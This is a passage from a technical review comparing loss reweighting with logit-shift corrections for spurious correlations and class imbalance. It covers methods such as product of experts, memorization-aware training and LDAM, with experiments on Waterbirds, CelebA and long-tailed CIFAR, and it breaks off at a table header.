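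The assumption that each example has one attribute value matters when the input is ambiguous. Suppose a bird is on a shoreline that fits "land" and "water" equally well, the bird's appearance depends only on its type, and the background's appearance depends only on its category. The right offset is the class-level one, which lowers the waterbird logit by 1.20 relative to the landbird logit. Treating the background as land lowers it by 4.13, and treating it as water raises it by 1.75. Either choice differs from the right offset by about 2.94, or a factor of 19 in the odds.

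Liu and colleagues use the biased network's top prediction as the attribute. They estimate P(y,a) by averaging the network's probabilities over examples with label y, with a moving average over small batches. This assumes a one-to-one association between labels and attribute values. In tests on coloured digits where two digits shared a colour, or one digit had two, keeping this assumption lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point in most cases. The full method also blends images from minority groups with majority images of the same class, so its benchmark results don't measure the effect of the shift alone.

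Tsirigotis and colleagues' unsupervised logit adjustment uses log P(y|a) instead of log P(y,a), which gives the same loss. The main model starts from the network trained without labels. The biased linear classifier also helps choose settings and the stopping time, so the method needs no group labels even for validation.

Tsirigotis and colleagues also study groups that are entirely absent from training, such as blue cubes when the data contain only red cubes and blue spheres. Reweighting cannot help because there are no blue cubes to weight, but a logit shift can still act through the blue spheres. It adds a large amount to the "sphere" logit for blue objects during training, so training does less to teach the model that blue means sphere. Whether the model then recognises a blue cube depends on what it learned about shape from other objects.

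### Product of experts

Clark and colleagues add the log-probabilities of their bias-only model, log b_y, to the main model's log-probabilities during training and use the main model alone afterwards. They justify this by splitting the input into the biased features and everything else. If the two parts are independent given the label, then

P(y | whole input) ∝ P(y | other features) · P(y | biased features) / P(y)

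The main model can therefore learn what the other features contribute while the bias-only model accounts for the bias. Clark and colleagues omit the division by P(y) because, in their tasks, the classes were equally common, the bias-only model couldn't easily capture class frequencies, or they wanted to remove the effect of those frequencies anyway.

Their weighting baseline gives each example a weight of 1 − b_y, where b_y is the bias-only model's probability for the true label. This is the focal-loss factor with γ = 1, except that the probability comes from the bias-only model instead of the model being trained. With two classes, 1 − b_y is the bias-only model's probability for the other class. The correspondence between weights and shifts then implies that this weighting is equivalent to the product of experts when data are unlimited and the model is fully flexible.

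With three classes, the shift and the weights differ. In one experiment, Clark and colleagues added a token to each sentence pair that named one of the three labels, and the named label was correct only 3% of the time. The bias-only model therefore gives the other two labels 48.5% each. Cancelling this pattern requires raising the named label's logit by log(0.485/0.03) = 2.78 relative to the others. The shift does that, but the weights are 0.97 for the named label and 0.515 for the others, which raises it by only 0.63. With random tokens, accuracy was 77.3% for the shift, 70.4% for the weights and 68.1% for plain training. This is a weakness of the formula 1 − b_y rather than of weighting in general, since weights of 1/b_y would have the same optimum as the shift.

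### Memorization-aware training step by step

Bayat and colleagues start from the two networks trained on separate halves of the data. The training procedure also flips some labels to make the networks more biased. Let f_ho(x) be the held-out logits for example x. The algorithm runs as follows.

1. Divide the held-out logits by a temperature τ and apply softmax. This gives p_ho(k|x), the probability of each predicted class k.
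2. For each true class y and predicted class k, add up p_ho(k|x) over the training examples with label y and divide by the number of examples. The result is a soft confusion matrix, J(y,k).
3. Divide each entry by the total for its predicted class. This gives C(y|k), the share of examples predicted as k that truly belong to y.
4. For each example, compute the calibrated probabilities p̄(y|x) = Σ_k C(y|k)·p_ho(k|x).
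5. Train a new model with the loss −log softmax(f(x) + log p̄(·|x)), evaluated at the true label, and stop when worst-group accuracy on validation data no longer improves. Predict with f(x) alone.

If the held-out predictions on Waterbirds followed the background perfectly, 56 of the 3,554 images predicted as landbirds would be waterbirds. The offsets for all 3,554 images would be log 0.016 = −4.15 for "waterbird" and −0.02 for "landbird", a difference of 4.13, the same as in logit correction. For ambiguous images, the averaging in step 4 avoids assigning each image a single attribute. In the shoreline example, it gives the right class-level offset if p_ho is an accurate probability for the background.

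Bayat and colleagues try temperatures of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1, which make most predictions nearly certain. At τ = 0.01, a gap of 1 between two held-out logits becomes a gap of 100, so using log p_ho directly would give the less likely class an offset of about −100. The confusion matrix prevents this because p̄(y|x) is a weighted average of the values C(y|k) and can't fall below the smallest of them. Suppose there are two classes, A and B, and 5% of the examples predicted as A are truly B. If B is more common among those predicted as B, then p̄(B|x) is at least 0.05, so the offset for B is never below log 0.05 = −3.00 and is at most log 19 = 2.94 lower than the offset for A.

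### Comparing the size of the corrections

Because weights correspond to shifts, all these methods can be compared on one scale. For two equally common classes, the table shows how far each method lowers the logit of the label to which the auxiliary model assigns the lower probability. Weights are converted into the shift that has the same optimum with unlimited data. The table leaves out class weights, assumes that 5% of the examples predicted as each class belong to the other, and uses the confidence after any temperature is applied.

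| Correction | Confidence 60% | 90% | 99% | 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just Train Twice, λ = 19 | 2.94 | 2.94 | 2.94 | 2.94 |
| Automatic feature reweighting, γ = 4.4 | 0.88 | 3.52 | 4.31 | 4.39 |
| Product of experts, or weights of 1 − b_y | 0.41 | 2.20 | 4.60 | 6.91 |
| Logit correction | 2.94 | 2.94 | 2.94 | 2.94 |
| Memorization-aware training | 0.36 | 1.82 | 2.77 | 2.93 |

How the method uses the auxiliary model's confidence matters more here than whether it applies a weight or a shift. Only the product-of-experts shift and the equivalent weights grow without limit as the auxiliary model becomes more certain.

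### Why the shift should fade in long training

The offsets in memorization-aware training have a fixed size, so the linear theory implies that the reported gains either arise before the shift's effect fades or depend on regularisation. This is an inference, but it is consistent with the procedure of Bayat and colleagues, which combines early stopping with weight decay, a penalty on large weights.

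The first steps of training suggest how an early benefit could arise. With all logits at zero and the Waterbirds offsets above, each of the 3,498 landbirds on land pulls with a force of 0.016, and each of the 56 waterbirds on land with 0.984. Each group's total is then 55, compared with 1,749 for the landbirds and 28 for the waterbirds in plain training. A land background therefore produces no net pull towards either class, and the network can start by learning features of the birds.

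Liu and colleagues trained only the last layer of a pretrained network on images where 5% of the examples conflicted with the spurious attribute. Group-balanced accuracy was 30.2% with the logit shift, 23.8% with loss weights and 20.8% with plain training. They attribute the gap between the shift and the weights to the theorem that weights lead to the max-margin classifier. But a fixed shift leads to the same classifier, so either training stopped well before reaching it, or the last layer could not separate the data.

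In practice, training can stop well before it reaches the max-margin limit. Zhang (2025), in *Group Robustness Under the Microscope*, found that a retrained last layer approaches the max-margin classifier so slowly that this convergence can't explain the gains from retraining. When the whole network is trained, however, loss weighting can still fail if training runs too long. On CelebA and on CivilComments, a dataset of online comments, upweighting the rarer class eventually caused worst-group accuracy to collapse. Zhang attributes this to overfitting on the minority group within that class.

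### Mislabelled examples

An auxiliary model can't easily tell a minority example from a mislabelled one. If a landbird on land is labelled "waterbird", the model predicts "landbird", just as it would for a real waterbird on land. The chest X-ray paper notes that generalised cross-entropy was originally designed for noisy labels, where hard examples should be ignored. Here, hard examples are emphasised instead. Tsirigotis and colleagues also note that minority examples can look mislabelled to the auxiliary model. If 1% of the landbirds on land in Waterbirds were mislabelled, they would add 35 false waterbirds on land to the 56 real ones.

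The bounded gradient partly protects shifts from wrong labels. With a weight of 19, a wrongly labelled example that has a margin of −6 under the main model produces a gradient twice as large as that of a real minority example at a margin of zero. With a handicap of 2.94, the two gradients are about equal, so a few wrong labels are less likely to outweigh real minority examples.

But the shift also shrinks the gradients of well-classified majority examples. Under either correction, one mislabelled example at a margin of −6 has as large a gradient as about 7,700 majority examples at a margin of 6 combined. With unlimited data and a fully flexible model, equivalent weights and shifts also have the same optimum, even when some labels are wrong.

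The size of the correction may matter more than whether it is applied as a weight or a shift. Suppose 2% of unmistakable landbirds on land are labelled "waterbird". With λ = 100, Just Train Twice would turn odds of 2 to 98 into about 2 to 1, and the model would predict "waterbird" for all of them. If the same share of all landbirds on land is mislabelled, the wrong labels also raise the frequency of "waterbird" among land images. As long as that frequency is at least 2%, a shift based on observed frequencies multiplies the odds by at most 49, which is not enough to make "waterbird" the more likely label. Weights based on the same frequencies would be equally safe. Direct tests of weights against shifts on mislabelled data seem to be lacking, so these conclusions rest on the formulas.

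### When the auxiliary model is poor

An auxiliary model that has also learned the genuine feature causes a different problem. If it makes no errors, the error set of Just Train Twice is empty and the method becomes plain training. A shift from the same model would give every true label a head start. With a head start of 4.60, an example's initial pull drops from 0.5 to 0.01, so the main model learns much more slowly from the examples that show the genuine feature.

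Weights can do the same damage if the auxiliary model makes a few errors. With 1% of examples misclassified and λ = 99, the errors have as much total weight as all the other examples, which cancels the genuine signal along with the spurious one. Just Train Twice has the advantage that a smaller λ can be chosen by validation. Raising the temperature could weaken the correction in memorization-aware training, since completely flat predictions would turn it into a class-level shift, but the temperatures tested are all far too low for that.

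An experiment by Liu and colleagues gives some direct evidence that shifts need a biased auxiliary model. On Waterbirds, they varied q in the generalised cross-entropy used to train the auxiliary model, which becomes closer to an ordinary model as q gets smaller. The accuracy of logit correction stayed between 88.6% and 90.7% for q from 0.3 to 0.9, but was 84.2% at q = 0.1.

Clark and colleagues compared two bias-only models on reading comprehension with misleading sentences added to the text. Both chose answers by word overlap with the question, but one ignored pronouns and numbers, which made it a closer match to the misleading sentences. The product of experts, a form of logit shift, raised the score by 4.6 points with the better-matched model and by 1.9 with the other. Reweighting the loss lowered the score by 1.0 with the better-matched model and raised it by 0.2 with the other, so in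 this test only the logit shift benefited from the better match. On a test of language inference with BERT, a pretrained language model, reweighting did slightly better than the product of experts, although results varied widely between runs.

An overconfident auxiliary model is another risk. If it assigns a probability of 99% where 90% would be right, a product of experts applies a shift of 4.60 instead of 2.20 and overcorrects the odds by a factor of 11. Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Uncertainty Calibration for Ensemble-Based Debiasing Methods*, prove that inaccurate uncertainty estimates can harm such methods. When they calibrated the bias-only auxiliary model first, their results on altered test data for language inference and fact checking consistently improved. Just Train Twice avoids the problem because it uses only the predicted class, and memorization-aware training limits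 the problem through its confusion matrix.

Even calibrated confidence may be reliable only on average. In another experiment by Clark and colleagues, an added token usually indicated the label but was random in a fifth of the examples, and a second token marked those examples. On them, the main model learned to offset the bias-only model's predictions, giving the indicated label an average probability of 22.5%, where an unbiased model would give 33%. This was fixed by having the main model learn a multiplier on log b_y for each input, which fell to zero on the random examples. On other tasks, the multiplier fell close to zero for all inputs, effectively removing the correction, so the method needed an extra penalty to prevent this.

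Some auxiliary models don't provide enough information to balance the groups. On CelebA, where the task is to recognise blond hair and the spurious attribute is gender, the auxiliary model does worst on blond men and second worst on blond women, who are 14 times as numerous. Extra weight on errors therefore goes mostly to the women. Qiu and colleagues trained a network to find weights that balance the groups, using only the auxiliary model's predictions and the true label, and it failed. Because weights correspond to shifts, a shift computed from the same predictions should have the same limitation. An auxiliary model trained to be more biased might separate blond men from blond women better, which would help both weighting and shifting.

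## Controlled experiments on synthetic and small datasets

In theory, three things determine whether a correction lasts: whether the model can separate its training data, how long training continues, and whether anything keeps the logits small. Researchers can control all three in small experiments. The results mostly agree with the theory, although several experiments leave out the comparison needed to distinguish the effects of loss weights from those of logit shifts.

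### How long the effect of weights lasts

In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2019) first used a linearly separable two-dimensional dataset with 512 points per class. They trained a logistic regression and a network with one hidden layer of 64 units for 10,000 epochs, using several ratios of class weights. The weights moved the decision boundary early in training, but by the end all the boundaries were close to the max-margin line.

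Their main experiment used cats and dogs from CIFAR-10, with 5,000 training images of each. They trained a network with five convolutional layers for 1,000 epochs, using weight ratios from 256:1 to 1:256. Because the classes were equally common, any systematic lean towards one label had to come from the weights. In early epochs, the share of test images that the network labelled "dog" closely followed the weights. By the end of training, the two had no clear relation, and test accuracy was between 80% and 85% at every ratio.

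Networks trained with different weightings also made similar predictions on individual images. On average, 82% of the 17 weightings agreed on a test image's label, compared with 78% of runs that differed only in their random starting point. The two figures aren't quite comparable, because Byrd and Lipton took a majority vote over nine runs for each weighting before comparing weightings, which removes much of the random variation.

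They then changed one condition at a time.

| Change | Effect of weights at the end of training |
|---|---|
| 5% of the labels in each class flipped | Very little |
| Adam instead of ordinary gradient descent | None apparent |
| L2 penalty of 0.001 on the model's weights | Partly restored |
| Dropout | None apparent |
| Residual network with batch normalisation | Present |
| Residual network without batch normalisation | None apparent |

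The run with flipped labels is a stronger test than the one with clean labels. If the labels are clean and every photograph clearly shows a cat or a dog, loss weights don't change the best classifier, even with unlimited data. With 5% of the labels flipped, a typical cat photograph has 19 to 1 odds of being labelled "cat", so with unlimited data any weight above 19 on dogs would make "dog" the best prediction for every image. The network fitted the flipped labels too, and the weights hardly changed its predictions.

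The results for L2 regularisation and dropout also fit the theory. Dropout randomly sets half the hidden units to zero at each training step but, unlike an L2 penalty, doesn't penalise large weights. The effect of batch normalisation is harder to explain, and Byrd and Lipton did not identify the mechanism. Batch normalisation rescales the values inside the network to a standard size, but it doesn't rescale the final layer, and they found that this layer's weights and logits still became large.

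In another experiment, Byrd and Lipton removed some of the cats or dogs from the training set and used weights to compensate. The networks still favoured the more common class. Removing examples can change which examples lie nearest the decision boundary, and weights can't replace the missing ones. They therefore suggest that deleting examples from the more common class may be an alternative to weighting when the dataset is large enough.

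Weights can nevertheless still have an effect when training stops at the usual time. Byrd and Lipton fine-tuned BERT to judge whether two sentences have the same meaning, which typically takes three or four epochs. With extreme weights, the share of pairs classified as paraphrases took more than 100 epochs to settle. Some networks trained on all ten CIFAR-10 classes took up to 200 epochs, while an earlier study that used weights on CIFAR-10 had trained for only 10.

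### Repeating the experiment on data that a line cannot separate

*Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (Vo, 2025) repeated much of this work and gave more attention to the "moons" dataset, 1,024 points in two interlocking crescents that a curve can separate but a straight line cannot. Across five runs, the class weights affected the final predictions of a logistic regression but not those of a small network. Both models used the same data, so the difference depended on whether the model could separate the two crescents.

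On cats and dogs, Vo used weight ratios from 1:128 to 128:1 and trained for 500 epochs. The share of images classified as "dog" converged to one half at about epoch 230 for all ratios. An L2 penalty again restored some of the weights' effect when the classes were balanced. But when one class was up to 16 times as common as the other, neither weights alone nor weights with the penalty corrected the imbalance. The penalty strength was 0.001, and a stronger penalty might have worked better.

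When one crescent had ten times as many points as the other, weighting improved both the small network and the logistic regression, which seems to contradict the other results. Unfinished training is a likely reason, since the network still gave every point the same label at some of the plotted stages. Vo reports 100,000 epochs for the synthetic experiments in one place and 10,000 in others, so it is hard to know how close the network was to its limit.

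Vo also tried weighting groups within classes, by merging cats and dogs into "animal" and cars and trucks into "vehicle", then changing the mix within each merged class. Validation accuracy was about 50.3% with weights, without them, and even when the training mix matched the test mix. Since all the models performed close to chance, this experiment is weak evidence about whether weights help minority groups.

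### Overlapping classes and plenty of data

Menon and colleagues tested the opposite regime, in which the classes overlap and examples are plentiful. They drew 10,000 training points from two round Gaussians centred at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), with 5% of the points in the rare class. They fitted a linear model with an intercept, measured its balanced error on another 10,000 points, and repeated the experiment 100 times. The best boundary passes through the origin, perpendicular to the line joining the centres.

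The comparison included plain training, the class-level shift, and two earlier margin losses, one by Cao and colleagues and the other by Tan and colleagues. Only the shift was consistent for balanced error in theory, and its boundary closely matched the best one. If both Gaussians have variance 1, the formulas for a fully flexible model give balanced errors of 18.1% for plain training, 16.9% for Cao's loss, 8.4% for Tan's, and 7.9% for the shift, which is the lowest possible.

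A post-hoc shift also reached the best balanced error when its multiplier was well chosen. Weight normalisation, an alternative that divides each class's logit by a power of the length of that class's weight vector, made the error worse at every setting. Dividing a negative logit by a positive number leaves it negative, so a rare class with a negative logit still scores below any class with a positive one. Subtracting an offset can reverse that order because it can change a logit's sign.

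Menon and colleagues did not include loss weights in this comparison. Their theorem implies that inverse-frequency weights would reach the same boundary, because such weights are also consistent and a linear model has the right form for these data. The experiment supports the logarithm of class frequency as the right offset, but it gives no reason to prefer shifting logits over weighting the loss.

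### More features than examples

Kini and colleagues compared additive shifts with logit scaling when there are few examples and many features. They drew 100 points from two Gaussians in 300 dimensions, and each point had a 10% chance of belonging to the rare class. The rare class was centred at a distance of 4 from the origin and the common class at a distance of 2. They then trained linear models on the first 5 to 300 features and averaged the results over 25 runs, each with 10,000 test points.

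With about 45 or more features, the models separated the training data, and Kini and colleagues kept training them well past separation. Models with an additive shift of the standard size, a handicap of log 9 = 2.20 for the rare class, ended with the same balanced error as the ordinary SVM. Models with logit scaling matched the cost-sensitive SVM, which had a lower balanced error.

They also recorded the balanced error throughout training. Weights and shifts gave a much lower error than scaling at first, but scaling gave a lower error later. Combining scaling with either weights or a shift avoided the high early error and still led to the cost-sensitive SVM. These runs therefore test what the theory says about both the early effect of weights and shifts and the lasting effect of scaling.

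The result doesn't mean that additive offsets are useless when a model separates its data. Suppose a linear model has an intercept that doesn't count towards the length of its weight vector. The ordinary SVM gives the nearest examples of the two classes logits of +1 and −1. The cost-sensitive SVM that requires δ times the margin for the rare class has a boundary at the same angle, and it predicts the rare class whenever the ordinary SVM's logit exceeds

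−(δ − 1)/(δ + 1)

With δ = 3, that threshold is −0.5. A post-hoc shift of the right size therefore gives the same classifier. In their supplement, Kini and colleagues use this connection to derive a formula for the best margin ratio on Gaussian data.

### A shift that grows during training

Bayat and colleagues compare weights and shifts directly in an appendix to their paper on memorization. They generated 100 points in two dimensions from two Gaussian classes and rescaled each feature to have mean 0 and variance 1. A logistic regression was trained in three ways:

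- plain training
- a loss weight of 0.1 on half the examples of one class, and 1 on all others
- an addition of 2‖w‖ to the logits of that same half

Plain training converged to the max-margin direction. Training with a reweighted loss took a different path to the same direction, while training with shifted logits converged to a different direction. Bayat and colleagues conclude that both corrections affect the path of training but "only shifts fundamentally alter the convergence behavior".

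The shift in this experiment is proportional to ‖w‖, and its strength isn't matched to that of the loss weight. Both corrections reduce the influence of the same examples, since adding to the logit of the correct class lowers an example's loss. At large margins, adding 2‖w‖ acts like multiplying the loss by exp(−2‖w‖). This factor is 0.14 when ‖w‖ is 1, close to the loss weight of 0.1 in the other run, but about 2 × 10⁻⁹ when ‖w‖ is 10. A loss weight that shrank at the same rate would also change the final direction. The experiment therefore compares a growing correction with a constant one, rather than logit shifting with loss reweighting.

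A head start of this size has nearly the same effect as removing the examples. It adds 2 to each example's distance from the boundary, while if the classes are equally common, each class centre is at most 1.41 from the midpoint between them after rescaling. For example, suppose one class has points at 1 and 3 on a line, and the other has a point at −1. The max-margin boundary is at 0, and training still converges there if the point at 1 has a weight of 0.1. If that point instead gets a head start of 2‖w‖, the boundary converges to 1, where it would be if the point were missing.

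The loss that Bayat and colleagues propose for real data uses fixed offsets instead. In the two-dimensional experiment, a weight of 0.1 corresponds to a fixed shift of log 10 = 2.30, whose effect should fade as the weight's did. The appendix doesn't include a run with this fixed shift, so, at least for the proposed method, it can't support the further claim that shifting makes precise early stopping less necessary.

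Bayat and colleagues call the clusters "overlapping", but the max-margin limit exists only if a line separates all 100 points. Overlapping distributions can produce a separable sample, and the convergence of the plain run suggests that this sample was separable. If it had not been, plain training would have settled on a finite weight vector, and a loss weight of 0.1 could have permanently changed the final boundary, as it did for Vo's logistic regression on the crescents.

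### Cows, camels and memorised noise

The main text of the same paper simulates a minority group in a task of telling cows from camels. In the training data, 90% of the animals appear on their usual background, grass for cows and sand for camels. One feature describes the animal and always agrees with the label. Another describes the background and is five times as large, so a model learns it faster. At test time, the background is unrelated to the label.

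Bayat and colleagues ran plain training with and without added noise features, which vary randomly between examples. Without the noise features, the model first relied on the background, then had to use the animal to fit the remaining 10% of the training examples, the cows on sand and camels on grass. It ended up classifying both groups well. With the noise features, the model instead identified these exceptions by their individual noise. Its training loss went to zero, but it failed on new examples of this kind.

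A calculation with the max-margin classifier shows why. Suppose there are 100 training examples, 10 of them exceptions, and the animal feature is exactly ±1 and the background feature ±5. Without noise, the classifier ignores the background, because any reliance on it lowers the margin of the exceptions. With 100 noise features of variance 1, and the noise in different examples treated as orthogonal, the animal contributes 0.28 to the margin of an animal on its usual background, and the background contributes 0.56. A cow on sand gets 0.28 − 0.56 = −0.28, so the model classifies a new one as a camel. For each such cow in the training set, the model adds 1.28 by memorising its noise, which brings the margin to 1. This requires smaller weights overall than relying fully on the animal, because only ten examples need it. The background outweighs the animal once there are more than about 47 noise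 features.

Memorization-aware training classified both groups well even with the noise features. With two spurious features, each with the same strength and the same 90% correlation, it was almost perfect on all eight groups, while plain training was no better than chance on the smallest ones.

These results show that the shift can help where plain training fails, but they don't include a weighted model, which could have a similar early effect. In the example with 100 animals, the usual backgrounds initially exert a total pull of 45, and the exceptions exert a total pull of 5 in the opposite direction. Offsets based on the 90% and 10% frequencies change both totals to 9, while a loss weight of 9 on the exceptions raises their total to 45. Either correction therefore cancels the initial net pull towards the background.

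### The order in which a network learns four digits

*Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early* tests how loss weights affect the model early in training, before their effect fades. The experiment uses four MNIST digit classes, two with 100 training images each and two with 10 each. It trains a three-layer convolutional network with Adam on batches of 64 images, using either unweighted cross-entropy or cross-entropy with weights inversely proportional to class frequency.

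The table gives the step by which the plainly trained network had learned each distinction on its training images. It also gives the times the paper's small model predicts, rescaled here so that the first predicted time matches the observed one.

| Distinction | Predicted step | Observed step |
|---|---|---|
| Common from common | 40 | 40 |
| Common from rare | 54 | 150 |
| Rare from rare | 126 | 183 |

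The order agrees with the prediction, but the network took almost three times as long as predicted to separate common digits from rare ones. This isn't surprising, given how much the small model simplifies. The dataset has 220 images, so 183 steps are about 50 passes through it.

With loss weights, the network had learned all the distinctions by about step 70. Under the small model, weights this strong should overcorrect, but the network learned common and rare classes at roughly the same pace.

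Test images showed a similar pattern. Under plain training, accuracy on the rare digits began to improve only after about 100 steps, and their loss rose at first. With weights, accuracy improved much earlier. When 0 and 1 were rare and 2 and 3 were common, the weighted network classified the rare digits correctly from the start. When 2 and 3 were rare instead, it learned them later, probably because 0 and 1 are easier to tell apart. Weights sped up the learning of rare digits in every combination tested, but the size of the effect depended on how hard those digits were.

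## Benchmarks with rare classes

Most published comparisons of loss weights and logit shifts use image datasets much larger than the four MNIST digits. Class sizes in these datasets fall gradually from many images to very few, a pattern called a long tail. A logit shift usually outperforms loss weights applied from the first step of training. Weights introduced late in training do much better, and in some tests they outperform the shift.

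### Long-tailed datasets and balanced test sets

CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 each have 50,000 small training photographs, split equally among 10 or 100 classes. Researchers create a long tail by deleting images so that each class is smaller than the one before by a constant factor. With an imbalance ratio of 100, the largest class in CIFAR-10 has 5,000 images and the smallest has 50, for a total of about 12,400. In CIFAR-100, class sizes range from 500 to 5. In a "step" version, half the classes keep all their images and the other half keep one in a hundred.

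Two larger benchmarks are ImageNet-LT, an artificially imbalanced subset of the ImageNet photo collection, and iNaturalist 2018, a naturally imbalanced set of wildlife photographs. *Class-Confidence Aware Reweighting for Long-Tailed Learning* (Jagati, Tembhurne and colleagues, 2026) lists 115,846 training images in 1,000 classes for ImageNet-LT and 437,513 in 8,142 classes for iNaturalist 2018.

The five rarest classes in long-tailed CIFAR-10 make up 7% of the training images. If the test images had the same proportions, a model could ignore those five classes and still score 93%. Researchers therefore usually leave the test set balanced, so that accuracy is 100% minus the balanced error. This also keeps 1,000 test images of the rarest CIFAR-10 class instead of 10. The iNaturalist test set has only three photographs per species, which is enough to estimate average accuracy over thousands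 of species but not accuracy on any single one.

### A margin loss and late weights

Cao, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Imbalanced Datasets with Label-Distribution-Aware Margin Loss*, proposed a loss and a training schedule that later papers often use as baselines. The loss, known as LDAM, comes from a bound on the test error of each class in separable data. Up to smaller terms, the bound for class y is proportional to

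1 / (γ_y · √n_y)

where n_y is the number of training examples in the class and γ_y is the smallest margin among them. With two classes, moving the boundary without rotating it takes margin from one class and gives the same amount to the other. The sum of the two bounds is smallest when γ_y² · √n_y is equal for both, which makes each margin proportional to n_y^(−1/4). A class with 1/100 as many examples should therefore have 3.16 times the margin.

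LDAM encourages such margins by subtracting a constant times n_y^(−1/4) from the true class's logit during training. In the version that Kini and colleagues describe, the amount subtracted is 0.5 for the rarest class and 0.16 for a class 100 times larger. Cao and colleagues also rescale the features and each class's weight vector to length 1, which stops the logits from growing without limit. The effect of the subtraction therefore need not fade, as the effect of a fixed shift does in an unrestricted linear model.

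The deferred reweighting schedule first trains the network with LDAM and no weights. When the learning rate drops, it weights the loss on each example by one over the size of its class for the rest of training. In results quoted by Menon and colleagues, adding this second stage lowered the balanced error from 26.7% to 23.0% on CIFAR-10, from 60.4% to 58.0% on CIFAR-100 and from 35.4% to 32.0% on iNaturalist.

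### Shifts during and after training

Menon and colleagues then tested logit shifts on the same benchmarks, with an imbalance ratio of 100 for the two CIFAR datasets. The table gives the balanced errors, averaged over five runs. The multiplier τ scales the offset log π_y, so τ = 1 is the standard class-level shift.

| Correction | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-LT | iNaturalist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
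| None | 27.2% | 61.6% | 53.1% | 38.7% |
| Post-hoc shift, τ = 1 | 22.6% | 58.2% | 49.7% | 34.0% |
| Post-hoc shift, best τ | 19.1% | 57.9% | 49.6% | 33.8% |
| Shift in training, τ = 1 | 22.3% | 56.1% | 48.9% | 33.6% |

With τ = 1, shifting the logits after training gives 61% to 94% of the improvement from shifting them during training. Most of the benefit therefore comes from moving the decision boundary of a network that has already learned useful features. The remaining benefit is largest on CIFAR-100, where shifting during training may have led to better features.

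Weight normalisation, which failed on the overlapping Gaussians, did better on these benchmarks. At its best setting, it came within 2.5 percentage points of the tuned post-hoc shift on all four datasets. But it relies on rare classes having shorter weight vectors. Menon and colleagues found this pattern on the CIFAR datasets when they trained using stochastic gradient descent with momentum, but not when they used Adam, so the method is ineffective with Adam. A shift based on class frequencies doesn't depend on the lengths of the weight vectors.

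On iNaturalist, LDAM with late weights had an error of 32.0%, compared with 33.6% for the in-training shift. The shift was slightly better on CIFAR-10 and almost two points better on CIFAR-100. Menon and colleagues took the LDAM results from the earlier paper and describe the set-ups as the same, but small differences between separately run experiments are weak evidence. With a deeper network and 200 epochs of training, LDAM without weights had an error of 29.5% on iNaturalist, compared with 30.1% for the shift.

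### Weights and shifts under one recipe

Menon and colleagues did not test ordinary class weights on these benchmarks, but Kini and colleagues included them in a comparison that follows the training set-up of Cao and colleagues. The table gives accuracy on balanced test images after training with an imbalance ratio of 100.

| Correction | CIFAR-10, long tail | CIFAR-10, step | CIFAR-100, long tail | CIFAR-100, step |
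|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.9% | 62.7% | 38.8% | 39.5% |
| Weights | 72.6% | 67.3% | 40.5% | 40.1% |
| LDAM | 73.4% | 66.6% | 39.6% | 39.6% |
| LDAM and late weights | 77.0% | 76.9% | 42.0% | 45.4% |
| Scaling | 79.6% | 73.3% | 42.6% | 44.1% |
| Shift | 80.8% | 78.2% | 42.9% | 45.7% |
| Shift and scaling | 80.8% | 79.1% | 43.5% | 46.5% |

The shift beats ordinary weights by 8.2 points on the long-tailed CIFAR-10 but only 2.4 on the long-tailed CIFAR-100. It also beats LDAM with late weights in all four columns, though only narrowly on CIFAR-100. Unlike the rows for plain training, shifts and scaling, the row for ordinary weights has no error bars, so its runs are less certain to have matched the others exactly.

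The comparison also favours the shift because Kini and colleagues tuned its multiplier τ on the test images but kept the strength of the weights fixed. Choi and Seo, who reused these settings, give τ = 2.25 for CIFAR-10. With this value, the offsets of the largest and smallest classes differ by 10.4, compared with 4.6 at τ = 1. In the post-hoc runs of Menon and colleagues, tuning τ improved the result on CIFAR-10 by 3.5 points, so tuning could explain a good part of the 8.2-point gap.

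The combined loss's small lead is also weak evidence. Its settings include the shift alone and scaling alone as special cases, so searching over all of its settings should do at least as well as either method on the images used for tuning.

Kini and colleagues also tracked how the combined loss behaves during training on the long-tailed CIFAR-10. With scaling alone, the network fitted about 93% of its training images after 200 epochs. Adding a shift raised this to about 97% and improved balanced accuracy. After 300 epochs, balanced accuracy was very close with and without the shift, which fits the theory that the effect of scaling lasts while that of a fixed shift fades. But this test used τ = −0.5, which in the paper's formula for many classes raises the logits of rare classes in the loss instead of lowering them, so we can't tell from it whether the usual shift also speeds up training.

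### Why late weights do better

On long-tailed CIFAR-10, ordinary loss reweighting improved plain training by only 0.7 points, while reweighting late in training improved LDAM by 3.7 points. On the step-imbalanced version, the gains were 4.6 and 10.3 points, respectively.

Cao and colleagues attribute the advantage of deferring reweighting to the features the network learns. They took networks from before the learning rate drop and trained a new linear classifier on each network's features, using a large balanced dataset. Features from plain training gave better results than features from training with loss weights or with more frequent sampling of rare classes. Deferred reweighting therefore lets the network learn its features from unweighted data. The learning rate is low by the time the loss weights are applied, so they don't change the network much.

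A calculation for CIFAR-10 suggests why applying weights early in training is disruptive. In a batch of 128 images, the rarest class appears about 0.5 times on average, so about 60% of batches contain none of its images. When one does appear, inverse-frequency weights make it count as much as 100 images of the largest class. The rare class therefore causes occasional large updates, always from the same 50 images. In Choi and Seo's version of deferred reweighting, the weights start at epoch 160, just as the learning rate falls by a factor of 100. An image with a weight of 100 then causes no larger a step than an unweighted image did before.

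Choi and Seo also found that loss weights produced worse features than logit shifts. They ran their minimax method, which favours the classes with the highest error, once with each. On the step version of CIFAR-10, they divided the distance from each class to its nearest neighbours by the spread of its own features. This ratio was 59% higher for cats and 105% higher for dogs with the shift. Accuracy on cats was 65.0% with the shift and 22.4% with weights, but accuracy on dogs was 59.4% with the shift and 74.6% with weights. The method adjusts its target frequencies as each model learns, so the targets may have differed between the two runs.

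Starting the loss weights late also leaves their effect less time to fade. If a network already fits its training data, weights introduced at epoch 160 still change the gradients, but training stops before their effect has much time to weaken. This follows from the theory of separable data, but these experiments don't distinguish it from the effects of better features and a lower learning rate.

### Newer comparisons

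The gap between shifts and ordinary weights persists in two 2025 studies that train both in the same way. Choi and Seo trained a 32-layer residual network (ResNet-32) on eight versions of CIFAR. The shift outperformed ordinary weights on all eight, both in balanced accuracy (by 1.2 to 14.0 points) and in accuracy on the worst class. The table gives balanced accuracy first and worst-class accuracy second. The imbalance ratio is 100 for CIFAR-10 and 10 for CIFAR-100.

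| Correction | CIFAR-10, long tail | CIFAR-10, step | CIFAR-100, long tail | CIFAR-100, step |
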